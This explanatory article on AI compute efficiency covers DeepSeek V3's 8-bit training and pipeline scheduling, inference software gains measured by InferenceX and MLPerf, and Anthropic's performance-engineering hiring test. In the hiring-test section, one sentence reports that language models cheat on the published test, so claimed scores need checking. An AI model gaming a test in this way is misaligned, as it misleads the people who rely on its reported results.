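Moving from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H800's theoretical speed, but 8-bit numbers have a narrow range. In the format DeepSeek chose, the largest value is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Engineers usually multiply a whole matrix by a scaling factor that brings its largest entry to 448, then divide by the same factor afterwards. If the largest entry is 10,000, the factor is 0.0448, and a typical entry of 0.02 becomes 0.0009, which rounds to zero.

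DeepSeek gave a separate scaling factor to each group of 128 neighbouring activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer) and to each block of 128 × 128 parameters. An extreme value affects only its own group or block. If the largest entry in a group is 2, the factor is 224, so 0.02 becomes 4.48. The format stores this as 4.5, an error of 0.4%.

When the H800's tensor cores add up 8-bit products, they keep only about 14 bits of the running total, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore move the partial sum after every 128 products to the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits, which apply the scaling factors and continue the addition in 32 bits. Moving the data slows the H800 somewhat. Blackwell's tensor cores can apply such scaling factors themselves.

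Attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts stayed at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. According to Zhao and colleagues, no developer of a large open model had trained in 8 bits before.

### Pipeline idle time and DualPipe

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs. Each training batch consists of micro-batches that pass through the stages one after another, forwards and then backwards, so GPUs sit idle at the start and end of the batch. In a common schedule, each GPU is idle in every step for

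$$(p-1)(F+B)$$

where $p$ is the number of stages, and $F$ and $B$ are the times one stage needs for the forward and backward pass of one micro-batch. DeepSeek's own schedule, DualPipe, reduces this to

$$\left(\tfrac{p}{2}-1\right)(F\&B+B-3W)$$

where $W$ is the part of the backward pass that works out the changes to the parameters, and $F\&B$ is the time for a forward and a backward pass that run together.

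For example, if $F$ is 1, $B$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $F\&B$ is 3, then with 16 stages and 40 micro-batches each GPU has $40 \times 3 = 120$ units of work. The common schedule adds $15 \times 3 = 45$ idle units, or 27% of the total time, while DualPipe adds $7 \times 2 = 14$, or 10%. In the real run, Zhao and colleagues measured 2.06 idle seconds in a step of 19.93 seconds, also 10%.

An earlier schedule called ZB1P, which postpones the $W$ part to fill gaps, would already have cut the idle time in this example to 15 units. DualPipe's larger benefit is hiding communication. It feeds micro-batches into both ends of the pipeline, so a GPU can pair one moving forwards with one moving backwards. While the data of one are on the network, the GPU does the arithmetic of the other. DeepSeek reports that this hides nearly all the traffic between experts. However, each GPU has to store two copies of its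 share of the parameters.

Sending data also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processors to pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink and add up the returning results. The tensor cores in those processors sit idle, which lowers the chip's peak computing speed by 15%. DeepSeek has asked chip makers to build separate circuits for this work.

### Stragglers and failures

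GPUs training the same model must synchronise at every step, so the slowest GPU, called the straggler, determines how long the step takes. If each GPU had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being slow in a given step, at least one would be slow in 87% of steps on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, and in practically every step on a cluster of 16,000.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a GPU can also fall behind because its experts receive too many tokens. V3's router adds a small number to each expert's score when choosing which experts will process a token. After every step, the training software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

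The failure rate rises in proportion to cluster size. The table below is illustrative and is based on assumed values of one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours and 15 minutes lost per failure to restarting and repeating work.

| GPUs in the run | Time between failures | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 24 hours | 1% |
| 16,000 | 3 hours | 8% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 50% |

A recovery procedure that is good enough for V3's cluster would therefore be useless on a very large one. Some hardware errors are worse than a crash because the chip's checks do not detect them, so the run continues with wrong numbers.

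Training can also go wrong without any hardware fault. V3's engineers never had to return to an earlier saved state. V4's did, because the training loss suddenly jumped, but this did not stop the jumps from recurring. Choosing experts with slightly older parameters helped, though it makes training about 20% slower while it is switched on. The software now does this only for a while after a jump, so it adds negligible time to the whole run.

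### Utilisation in published runs

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) puts utilisation in that run at 38 to 43%. V3's utilisation was 43.7% counting the attention scores that the causal mask removes, and 38.9% without them. *MegaScale* (2024) reports higher utilisation at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on chips of the A100's generation.

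| Run | Chip | GPUs | MFU, 16-bit peak | teraFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | Ampere generation | 12,288 | 55.2% | about 172 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | H100 | up to 16,000 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 2,048 | 38.9–43.7% | 385–432 |

ByteDance's utilisation fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the run grew from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs. The batch size stayed the same, so each GPU had less work per step. In a smaller test, overlapping communication with arithmetic raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points. Newer chips are much faster but harder to keep busy, so the runs on them have lower percentages in the table but more than twice the speed.

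V3 and Llama 3 reached about the same share of the same 16-bit peak, but V3 did most of its multiplications in 8 bits. It used only 19 to 22% of the 8-bit peak. If 8-bit numbers made V3 about 50% faster, as they did for large models in *LLMQ*, a 16-bit run on the same cluster would have reached only 26 to 29% of the 16-bit peak. The 8-bit format probably made up for much of what DeepSeek lost to slow links and reserved processors.

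Utilisation also depends on how accurate the advertised peak is. *LLMQ* reached only three quarters of the peak on the L40S, another NVIDIA chip, with a single large matrix multiplication and no network involved. The same kind of test slightly exceeded the advertised peak on two consumer chips. Published utilisation figures haven't risen steadily since 2024. The reported figure for the 2026 Beam run was 21%, about half of what Meta and DeepSeek had reached, though the developers may have calculated utilisation from different peaks.

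### What V3 cost and where the savings came from

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months and priced the run at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Phase | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

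The total leaves out all earlier research and trial runs, as well as the training of the DeepSeek-R1 model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate during post-training. It is also not what DeepSeek would have paid to buy the cluster.

The GPU-hour total may also omit time lost to failures. At the measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the published pre-training figure. Either V3 lost almost no time to interruptions, or DeepSeek calculated the hours from the speed of uninterrupted training.

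Llama 3 is a good comparison for measuring V3's savings because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly the same number as V3. At 2,448 billion FLOP per token and the utilisation in the survey, Llama 3's training works out to 24 to 27 million H100-hours, nine to ten times as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training. Both runs did about the same amount of arithmetic per GPU per second, so nearly all of the difference comes from V3 needing less arithmetic per token.

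| Source of gain | Compared with | Gain | Factor in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 9.8 times | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Sparse experts | Dense model, 72 billion parameters | 1.6 times | Algorithmic efficiency |
| 8-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers | at most 2, perhaps 1.5 | Peak FLOP per joule |
| Hiding communication | No overlap at all | at most 2 | Utilisation |

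The first two rows show that the answer depends heavily on which dense model V3 is compared with. V3 outscored both in DeepSeek's own tests, so the larger figure is defensible, but better training data may account for part of it. The last row is also generous, because other developers overlap communication with arithmetic too.

Custom kernels matter here mainly because the other remedies need them. Without them, the fine-grained scaling would have been too slow and the overlap impossible. *DeepSeek-V4* measures a kernel's effect more directly. Combining the experts' arithmetic and communication in a single kernel made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong separate kernels. However, the combined kernel loads the arithmetic units, memory and network so heavily at once that the chip can reach its power limit and slow down. DeepSeek wants future chips to have more power headroom,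 so some of the gains from better kernels may require more electricity per chip.

### V4 and 4-bit numbers

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for V4-Pro and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ for V4-Flash, compared with $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ for V3.

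V4-Flash therefore took about a quarter less arithmetic to train than V3, yet DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4-Flash beats the base version of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of the company's tests. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but DeepSeek did not use it to save computing, since it also trained V4-Pro with three times the arithmetic of V3.

Both models use 4-bit numbers, which DeepSeek introduced in post-training to make the models cheaper to run. They therefore did not speed up the main part of training. In each step, the software rounds the experts' parameters to 4 bits, then converts them back to 8 bits for the multiplication, so the model learns to tolerate the rounding but the arithmetic still runs at 8-bit speed. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers, although DeepSeek estimates that future chips could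 do it a third more efficiently. To get the doubled 4-bit rate that NVIDIA lists for GB200, developers would have to round the activations to 4 bits too.

The benefit comes when the model generates text, because the chip has to read only half as much parameter data. This helps users and also speeds up reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model learns from its own answers.

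### Whether chips matter less

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, NVIDIA's shares fell 17% in a day. Many people took this to mean that clever software had made large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. *DeepSeek-V4*, in the newsletter weijinresearch, points out that NVIDIA's shares rose more than 4% on the day DeepSeek released V4.

V3 is good evidence that a developer can match an older model with a tenth of the GPU-hours, but weak evidence that a developer can do without advanced chips, since the H800 has the full 16-bit speed of the H100, then among the fastest chips available. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a competitor with ten times as many chips can use them and still have ten times the effective compute.

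The restrictions limited the number of chips as well as the links between them. DeepSeek's network design can connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Even V4-Pro's pre-training took about a tenth of the $10^{26}$ FLOP that Ostrovsky gives for a recent frontier run. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning.

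At V4's launch, DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. The South China Morning Post reports that the company expected throughput problems until the second half of 2026, when Huawei was due to ship large numbers of its Ascend 950 systems. A month after the launch, DeepSeek made a 75% price cut for Pro permanent. The compute shortage may have eased by then, or DeepSeek may have wanted to win customers.

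It is unclear how far Huawei's chips have replaced NVIDIA's in training. Fortune (2026) writes that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4, but Gizchina writes that the company has not disclosed the hardware. DeepSeek's report confirms only that the engineers tested their communication method on both companies' chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on a large Ascend system, which is a much smaller job than pre-training.

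ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cites unnamed insiders who said that moving the training software from NVIDIA to Ascend chips delayed V4, and that a serious training failure occurred in mid-2025 while the company was adapting to different chips. They also said DeepSeek had postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash. If they are right, the software skill that made V3 possible did not prevent a long delay when DeepSeek had to change chips. DeepSeek cannot count on a quick increase in supply either, because American restrictions on chipmaking equipment have also limited how many Ascend chips Huawei can produce.

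## InferenceMAX: speed gains on chips already installed

DeepSeek designed V3 around the chips that would train it. A company that serves a finished model has less freedom, but it can still replace the software that runs the model. In October 2025 SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX, an open benchmark that repeats the same tests as this software changes, so it measures how much new software speeds up installed chips. The benchmark, since renamed InferenceX, runs open models on several generations of NVIDIA and AMD chips.

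### Speed per chip and speed per user

In each test, a program keeps a fixed number of requests running on a server. A typical request has about 8,000 tokens of random text as its prompt and asks for 1,000 tokens of output. The benchmark records throughput, the tokens per second that each GPU processes, and interactivity, the tokens per second that each user receives. Running more requests at once generally raises throughput and lowers interactivity. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* gives these results for GLM-5, a Chinese open model, on a server with eight H200 chips in May 2026:

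| Requests at once | Tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 348 | 84 | $1.13 |
| 8 | 490 | 60 | $0.80 |
| 16 | 676 | 40 | $0.58 |
| 32 | 852 | 25 | $0.46 |
| 64 | 847 | 21 | $0.46 |

Throughput includes the prompts. With four requests, the users together receive about 338 tokens per second, while the eight GPUs process 2,783.

The cost column shows the hourly cost of a GPU, which SemiAnalysis estimates at $1.41 for an H200, divided by the tokens it processes in an hour. With 16 requests, the GPU processes 2.43 million tokens an hour, at $0.58 per million. Serving each user faster therefore costs more per token. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) estimate that serving DeepSeek-R1 on B200 chips costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user and about $4 at 125. They use this difference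 to explain why Anthropic charges 6 to 12 times as much for a mode that runs its Opus 4.6 model 2.5 times as fast.

For an operator short of electricity, the more useful figure is tokens per second per megawatt:

$$\text{tokens per second per MW} = \frac{\text{tokens per second per GPU}}{\text{MW per GPU}}$$

Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, calculate the power figure in tokens per megawatt by adding up the maximum rated power of every component, along with cooling and conversion losses. The figure therefore represents power reserved from the grid, not IT power or measured consumption. A B200 needs 2.17 kW by this measure, so one megawatt supports about 461 chips. Chen and colleagues also note that electricity and data-centre rent usually make up less than 20% of the total cost. A chip that produces 20% fewer tokens per megawatt is therefore less than 4% worse on cost,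 so the difference matters greatly only to companies that can't buy more power.

### Why generating text is often memory-bound

A server first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, the tensor cores do many calculations for each parameter they read. During decode, the chip must reread the model's active parameters for every new token, along with the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which it keeps in the KV cache.

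Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. At 8 bits, each parameter is one byte, so serving a single user takes about 2 FLOP per byte read from memory. A B200 can do about 4,500 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits and read 8 TB/s, so it needs about 560 FLOP per byte to keep its tensor cores busy. By the roofline rule, a B200 serving one user could therefore use less than half a percent of its arithmetic speed.

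Batching solves much of this problem, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for every request in the batch. At 2 FLOP per byte for each request, a dense model would need about 280 requests to balance arithmetic and memory. R1 would need about 9,000 across the GPUs that share the experts, because each of the 256 experts in a layer processes on average one token in 32. Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each user has a separate one, and these caches also take up memory that a larger batch would need.

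For a single user, even memory bandwidth is rarely the limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that eight B200s running GLM-5 with 4-bit numbers could generate 3,047 tokens per second, because they can read 64 TB/s in total and need to read about 21 GB per token. The fastest conventional result for the 8,000-token test was 181 tokens per second, on newer chips. Much of the gap is time lost between kernels, since a server launches thousands of them and each has to start, synchronise and finish.

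TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode phase into one continuously running kernel, reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s. It used 8-bit numbers, for which the memory bandwidth limit is about half as high, and it reached only 22% of that limit. It served only one request at a time, at 160 tokens per second per GPU.

### Four ways to raise throughput

Operators can make batches more effective by spreading a model's experts over more chips. If eight GPUs share R1's experts, each holds 32 experts per layer. With 64 GPUs, each holds four, and eight times as many tokens reach an expert each time a chip reads that expert's parameters. This arrangement also leaves more memory for KV caches. It needs fast links between chips, which is why NVIDIA's GB200 racks, with 72 connected GPUs, produced almost three times as many tokens per GPU as ordinary B200 servers at 60 tokens per second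 per user. At 130 tokens per second per user, batches were small enough for one server and the advantage nearly disappeared.

Running prefill and decode on separate GPUs stops new prompts from interrupting answers that the server is already generating. It also lets the operator tune each group of GPUs for its own task. For long prompts and short answers at high throughput, the best settings used more prefill machines than decode machines, for example seven to two. However, the KV cache, often hundreds of megabytes per request, has to cross the network before the answer can begin.

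Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each reading of the parameters. A small model, or extra layers in the main one, guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks them in a single pass. If each guess is right with probability $a$, and the server makes $k$ guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k$$

PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes a one-line bug fix that raised the share of accepted guesses in speculative decoding from 0.57 to 0.70. With three independent guesses, this would raise output from 2.08 to 2.53 tokens per pass, or 22%. In an extreme case, Patel and colleagues found that speculative decoding cut the cost of serving R1 on GB300 systems from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens per second per user. With large batches, the tensor cores are already busy, so checking guesses competes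 with other work and can lower throughput.

Lower precision reduces the parameter data that a chip has to read. According to LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, moving the experts from 8 to 4 bits also halves the data sent to them and frees memory for larger batches. Unlike better scheduling, lower precision changes the model's calculations and can reduce its accuracy. SGLang's engineers added an option to round V4's activations to 4 bits as well, and PyTorch reports negligible loss of accuracy. Patel and colleagues measured very slightly lower scores for R1 at 4 bits than at 8, but they used school mathematics problems that are too easy to reveal small losses reliably.

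### The same chips at two dates

SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* reports that a new version of SGLang in December 2025 raised throughput with four requests from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU, a factor of 1.79. The chips, model and precision stayed the same, so the gain came from the software alone. The new version launched groups of kernels together, which helps most when the server has few requests.

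The series for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is longer. On the day of its release in April 2026, B200s running vLLM, another open serving program, processed 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt at 50 tokens per second per user. By 5 June the figure was nearly 500,000, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Per chip, throughput rose from about 650 to almost 1,085 tokens per second. They attribute the gain to better kernels for the experts, 4-bit parameters, spreading the experts across more chips and improved scheduling.

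| Chip and model | Period | Comparison at | Gain from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, R1 | one SGLang version, December 2025 | 4 requests | 1.79 times |
| B200, V4-Pro | April to June 2026 | 50 tokens/s per user | about 1.7 times |
| GB300, V4-Pro, no speculation | April to June 2026 | 40 tokens/s per user | 2.1 times |
| GB300, V4-Pro, with speculation | to June 2026 | 80 tokens/s per user | 2.6 times |
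| H200, R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | whole curve | none |

PyTorch's headline gain for GB300 is much larger, from 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU. However, only the later result uses speculative decoding, which SGLang supported for V4 within three days of the release. The gains of 2.1 and 2.6 times therefore measure the software improvement better.

The largest gains came where the software had started out very slow. On AMD's MI355X, V4-Pro began at about 20 tokens per second per GPU because many operations had no suitable kernel and ran through slow general-purpose code. After 26 days and 31 performance changes, it reached 2,256, about 110 times as fast. By contrast, the H200's software was already close to the chip's limit on R1, and Patel and colleagues found no improvement with NVIDIA's own serving program over four months.

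For a site with 1 GW of grid power and B200 chips, the improvement on V4-Pro would be equivalent to adding roughly 650 MW, provided the site served only this model at this speed. That is more than twice the 290 MW from raising training utilisation from 35% to 45%, but the baseline is easier to beat because it is the software available on the day of the model's release. Much of the tuning starts again when the operator switches to a model with a new design, so the gains on R1 and V4 can't be multiplied together. Faster inference shortens the reinforcement learning in post-training but doesn't speed up pre-training. It does free chips for pre-training, unless cheaper tokens lead users to request more of them.

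### Compared with buying the next chip

In the same benchmark in October 2025, an H100 (Hopper) running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, produced 900,000 tokens per second per megawatt. A B200 (Blackwell) produced 2.8 million, or 3.1 times as many. At a higher speed of about 180 tokens per second per user, the B200 produced seven times as many as the H100. The gain from Hopper to Blackwell was clearly larger than the gain from six weeks of work on V4-Pro, but part of the Blackwell gain also came from software.

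The GLM-5 tests partly separate the chip's contribution from that of software. The B200 delivered up to 3.65 times the H200's performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis attributes a factor of about 1.2 to the newer chip and a further factor of 2.4 to 3.0 to a 4-bit version of the model and the kernels written for it. A B200 costs $1.95 an hour, 1.38 times as much as an H200, so the gain per GPU is up to 5 times, with the chip at unchanged precision contributing a factor of about 1.7. The chip's contribution per megawatt would be smaller because a B200 needs more power. On this evidence, a few weeks of software work on one model produced roughly the same gain as replacing the chips without using their new number format.

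SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern with Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. With parameters stored as 4-bit integers, B200s were only about 10% cheaper per token than H200s. Switching the same B200s to NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, which their tensor cores can multiply directly, cut the cost per token by a further factor of 2.45 to 2.74.

Gains within a chip generation are smaller. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* put the B300 17% ahead of the B200 on one model and 23% ahead on another at the same precision. The gain was larger between the 72-GPU versions in a separate test of V4-Pro. GB300 reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of GB200 because its 50% larger memory allowed better use of the experts.

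Patel and colleagues also report a much larger figure, with GB300 up to 100 times as fast as an H100 system at 116 tokens per second per user, but the H100 system used 8-bit numbers and was close to its maximum speed per user. Per dollar, Blackwell produced 65 times as many tokens at that speed and 9.7 times as many at 40 tokens per second per user. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), AMD objected to a similar comparison by NVIDIA. NVIDIA had claimed 50 times as many tokens per watt for GB300 with 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding as for Hopper with 8-bit numbers. AMD sells the competing chip, but its complaint about the different settings is fair.

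### MLPerf as a check

MLPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides evidence from outside SemiAnalysis. Companies submit results in rounds under common rules. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 system running R1 in the server test, which limits response times, processed up to 2.7 times as many tokens in the April 2026 round as in its first submission six months earlier, on the same hardware and with the same power. This software gain was larger than the gain from moving from GB200 to GB300, which was at most 1.4 times as fast on R1 in the earlier round, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*.

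StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* lists combined kernels, better balancing of attention across GPUs, and separate prefill and decode as reasons for the improvement. The switch to 4-bit numbers cannot explain it, because NVIDIA had already converted R1 for the first submission. gentic.news' *Nvidia Claims MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with 288-GPU Blackwell Ultra Systems* reports a gain of only 1.5 times on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, an older dense model.

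The MLPerf results confirm the size of the gains in InferenceX but are not independent of the chip maker. The cloud company Nebius achieved the April result, and its *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* describes close engineering work with NVIDIA. The gains were also measured against the first submission for a new system, when easy improvements are most likely to remain.

### What limits the benchmark

Frontier developers run their own models on private software. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek's design because they believe it resembles OpenAI's, but even similar models may run on different software. Patel and colleagues write that the leading laboratories already combine 4-bit numbers, prefill run separately from decoding, and experts spread across many chips. Where open programs are still adding these techniques, part of their measured gain comes from catching up with those laboratories, so a frontier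 developer would gain less on the same chips.

NVIDIA and AMD supply machines and submit settings for the tests. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) describes joint work to optimise software for the benchmark, so an ordinary operator may get less speed from the same chips. Broken software can also score well on speed tests. After V4-Pro's release, NVIDIA's serving program ran it with a kernel built for a narrower model. NVIDIA's engineers had removed the check that would have stopped this, and for more than a week the default settings produced invalid text without crashing. InferenceX now includes accuracy tests, which would catch errors this large.

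Random prompts are another weakness, because real conversations repeat much of their earlier text and a server can reuse the results it stored for that text. SemiAnalysis has added AgentX, a test that replays real programming sessions. Its median prompt has 140,000 tokens, and a server could in theory reuse stored results for 99.2% of the tokens in the median request. Gains measured on fresh 8,000-token prompts may not carry over to these sessions.

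The power figures are less certain than the speeds. Since SemiAnalysis uses a fixed 2.17 kW for each B200, its tokens per megawatt rise in proportion to throughput, even if better kernels make the chip draw more electricity. The actual gain in tokens per unit of energy may therefore be less than 1.7 times. The fixed figure is reasonable for an operator that must reserve the maximum power anyway. SemiAnalysis takes its power and cost estimates from models that it sells to the industry and advertises in the same articles. Outsiders can rerun the speed tests, because the code is public, but they can't check those models as easily.

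These gains needed no new chips or grid connections, but they did need skilled labour. Shan and colleagues estimate the work on V4 at thousands of engineering hours. Engineers also need machines for testing. In February 2026, the vLLM project had no MI355X in its automated tests, and its maintainers said they could not support new models on AMD chips from the day of release.

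## Anthropic's hiring test and the supply of performance engineers

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train its Claude 3 Opus model. It was spending much more on chips than before but had too few performance engineers, who make models run faster on given hardware. Tristan Hume, a lead on its performance team, asked for applicants on Twitter, and more promising people replied than his colleagues had time to interview. He then spent two weeks writing a take-home test, as he recounts in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in early 2026. More than 1,000 candidates have since completed the test, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them.

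### A simulated chip

The test uses an imaginary AI chip that Hume simulated in Python, with some features of Google's TPUs. Applicants receive a working but slow program, and their score is the number of clock cycles the chip needs to run their improved version. A display shows every instruction, so they can see which parts of the chip are idle. They may use AI tools, as they would at work.

The chip can perform many operations at once, but the programmer has to arrange this. A vector instruction applies the same operation to many numbers, and several execution units can work in the same cycle if the programmer finds independent operations for them. In the first version of the test, the chip also had several cores. The chip's fast memory is small, and the program has to move data in and out of it explicitly, whereas an ordinary processor does this automatically.

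The task sends a batch of items through a tree, a branching data structure, choosing a branch for each item at every step. Each item's next step depends on its last, but the items are independent of one another, so the chip can process many together. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the published version has 256 items and 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps. The unoptimised program takes 147,734 cycles, about 36 per step. A program that takes 1,790 cycles, a very good score, completes more than two steps per cycle.

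Hume left deep learning out of the test because most performance engineers had not worked on it and could learn it on the job. The test seems to have predicted job performance well. One early applicant scored far above the others, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. The software was using 32-bit numbers to calculate positions in a large array, and the results were too large to fit.

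### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, according to Hume, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by leaving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the solutions people had written within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the starting point for a second version of the test. He also removed the multiple cores, added new features to the chip and cut the time limit to two hours.

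The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's threshold for applicants in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that it could not get past the memory bandwidth limit. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a trick that avoided the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

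The table compares Claude's results with the 18,532 cycles taken by the second version's starting code. All but the casual session used a harness, software that lets a model use more computing on a problem.

| Model and working time | Clock cycles | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 8.6 times |
| Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 | 10.4 times |
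| Opus 4.5, 2 hours | 1,579 | 11.7 times |
| Sonnet 4.5, many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | 12.0 times |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 12.5 times |
| Opus 4.5, many hours, improved harness | 1,363 | 13.6 times |

Extending Opus 4.5's time from 2 to 11.5 hours cut the cycle count by only 6%. The fastest human solution without a time limit was still substantially better than any of these results, though Hume does not give its cycle count.

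The figures are Anthropic's results for its own models, but outsiders can run the published test. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to reach 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3. Another two hours barely improved the result. Within days of publishing the code, Anthropic (2026) added warnings about language models cheating, so claimed scores need checking.

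Hume did not want to ban AI tools, which his engineers use every day. He also rejected requiring applicants to do much better than Claude. People typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude has made changes that they have to understand too.

For a third version, Hume first tried a problem from his own work, swapping the rows and columns of a table without causing bank conflicts. A chip's fast memory often consists of banks that each serve one request at a time. If the eight entries of each row are in eight different banks, the chip can read a row in one cycle. The entries of a column are then all in the same bank, so they conflict and take eight cycles to read. Opus 4.5 avoided the swap by reorganising the whole computation. When Hume ruled that out and gave it more time to think, it solved the original problem too. Engineers have struggled with bank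 conflicts on many chips, so Claude's training data contained plenty of examples.

Anthropic now uses puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set, for which there are far fewer examples. Early scores match the quality of candidates' previous work, but Hume regrets that the puzzles no longer resemble the job. His engineers now spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing whole systems, checking that those systems are correct, and simplifying code that Claude has written. Claude's scores are weak evidence of how well it would do this work, because the test was a small, fully specified problem that was scored automatically.

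### What the job requires

A performance engineer has to understand the chip, the numerical methods and the model. To train V3 in 8 bits, for example, DeepSeek's engineers had to know how imprecisely the H800 adds up 8-bit products and which parts of the model could tolerate low precision. Someone who knew only the chip might have written a fast kernel that ruined the training run.

A problem at any level of the software can also make a program slow. Harvard Edge's *From CPU Transparency to GPU Complexity*, university course notes, describes the layers between a Python program and an NVIDIA chip, including several libraries and two kinds of low-level code. Anthropic's *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025), a job advertisement, lists experience with most of these layers, low-precision numbers and communication between GPUs, but does not require applicants to have all of it. Accel's *Performance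 Engineer*, a similar listing on an investor's job board, includes tracing sudden network delays.

Some of these skills require practice on large clusters. The specialist in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* expects new numerical failures to appear at each larger scale, and an engineer with a single server will never see them. Even chip makers can be short of machines. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reports that AMD claimed to rent about 8,000 of its own MI300 chips for software development, but that perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 were consistently available. AMD's engineers had enough single servers but too little time on clusters. NVIDIA had 15,600 H100s in just two of its internal clusters.

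Experience with one company's chips is only partly useful on another's. When a group of threads on an NVIDIA GPU has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another group. On a TPU, the compiler or the programmer plans in advance what each unit will do in each cycle, much as in Hume's test. Amazon's Trainium has separate engines for matrices, vectors and other work, which the program has to synchronize. The three also have different programming languages and tools for measuring performance.

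Code transfers between chips even less well than skills do. Lattner (2025) argues in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* that automatically translating programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, never gives great performance, because programmers design them around the details of the company's chips. Engineers can adapt, and Anthropic's separate vacancy for a *TPU Kernel Engineer* accepts experience with GPUs or other accelerators. But Anthropic has used all three kinds of chip, so it still needs someone to do the work for each one.

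### The evidence for a shortage

Vlad Feinberg, who leads pre-training at Google DeepMind, says in Peterman's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead* that all the frontier developers have "voracious demand" for kernel skills. In a post quoted in Latent Space's *How to land a job at a frontier lab (on Pretraining)* (2026), he calls performance work the biggest bottleneck in all work on language models.

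Anthropic first advertised its GPU post in September 2025 and was still advertising it in August 2026. In May it added *Performance Engineer, Inference Systems* (2026). Anthropic accepts applications continuously, so the eleven-month advertisement may have produced many hires.

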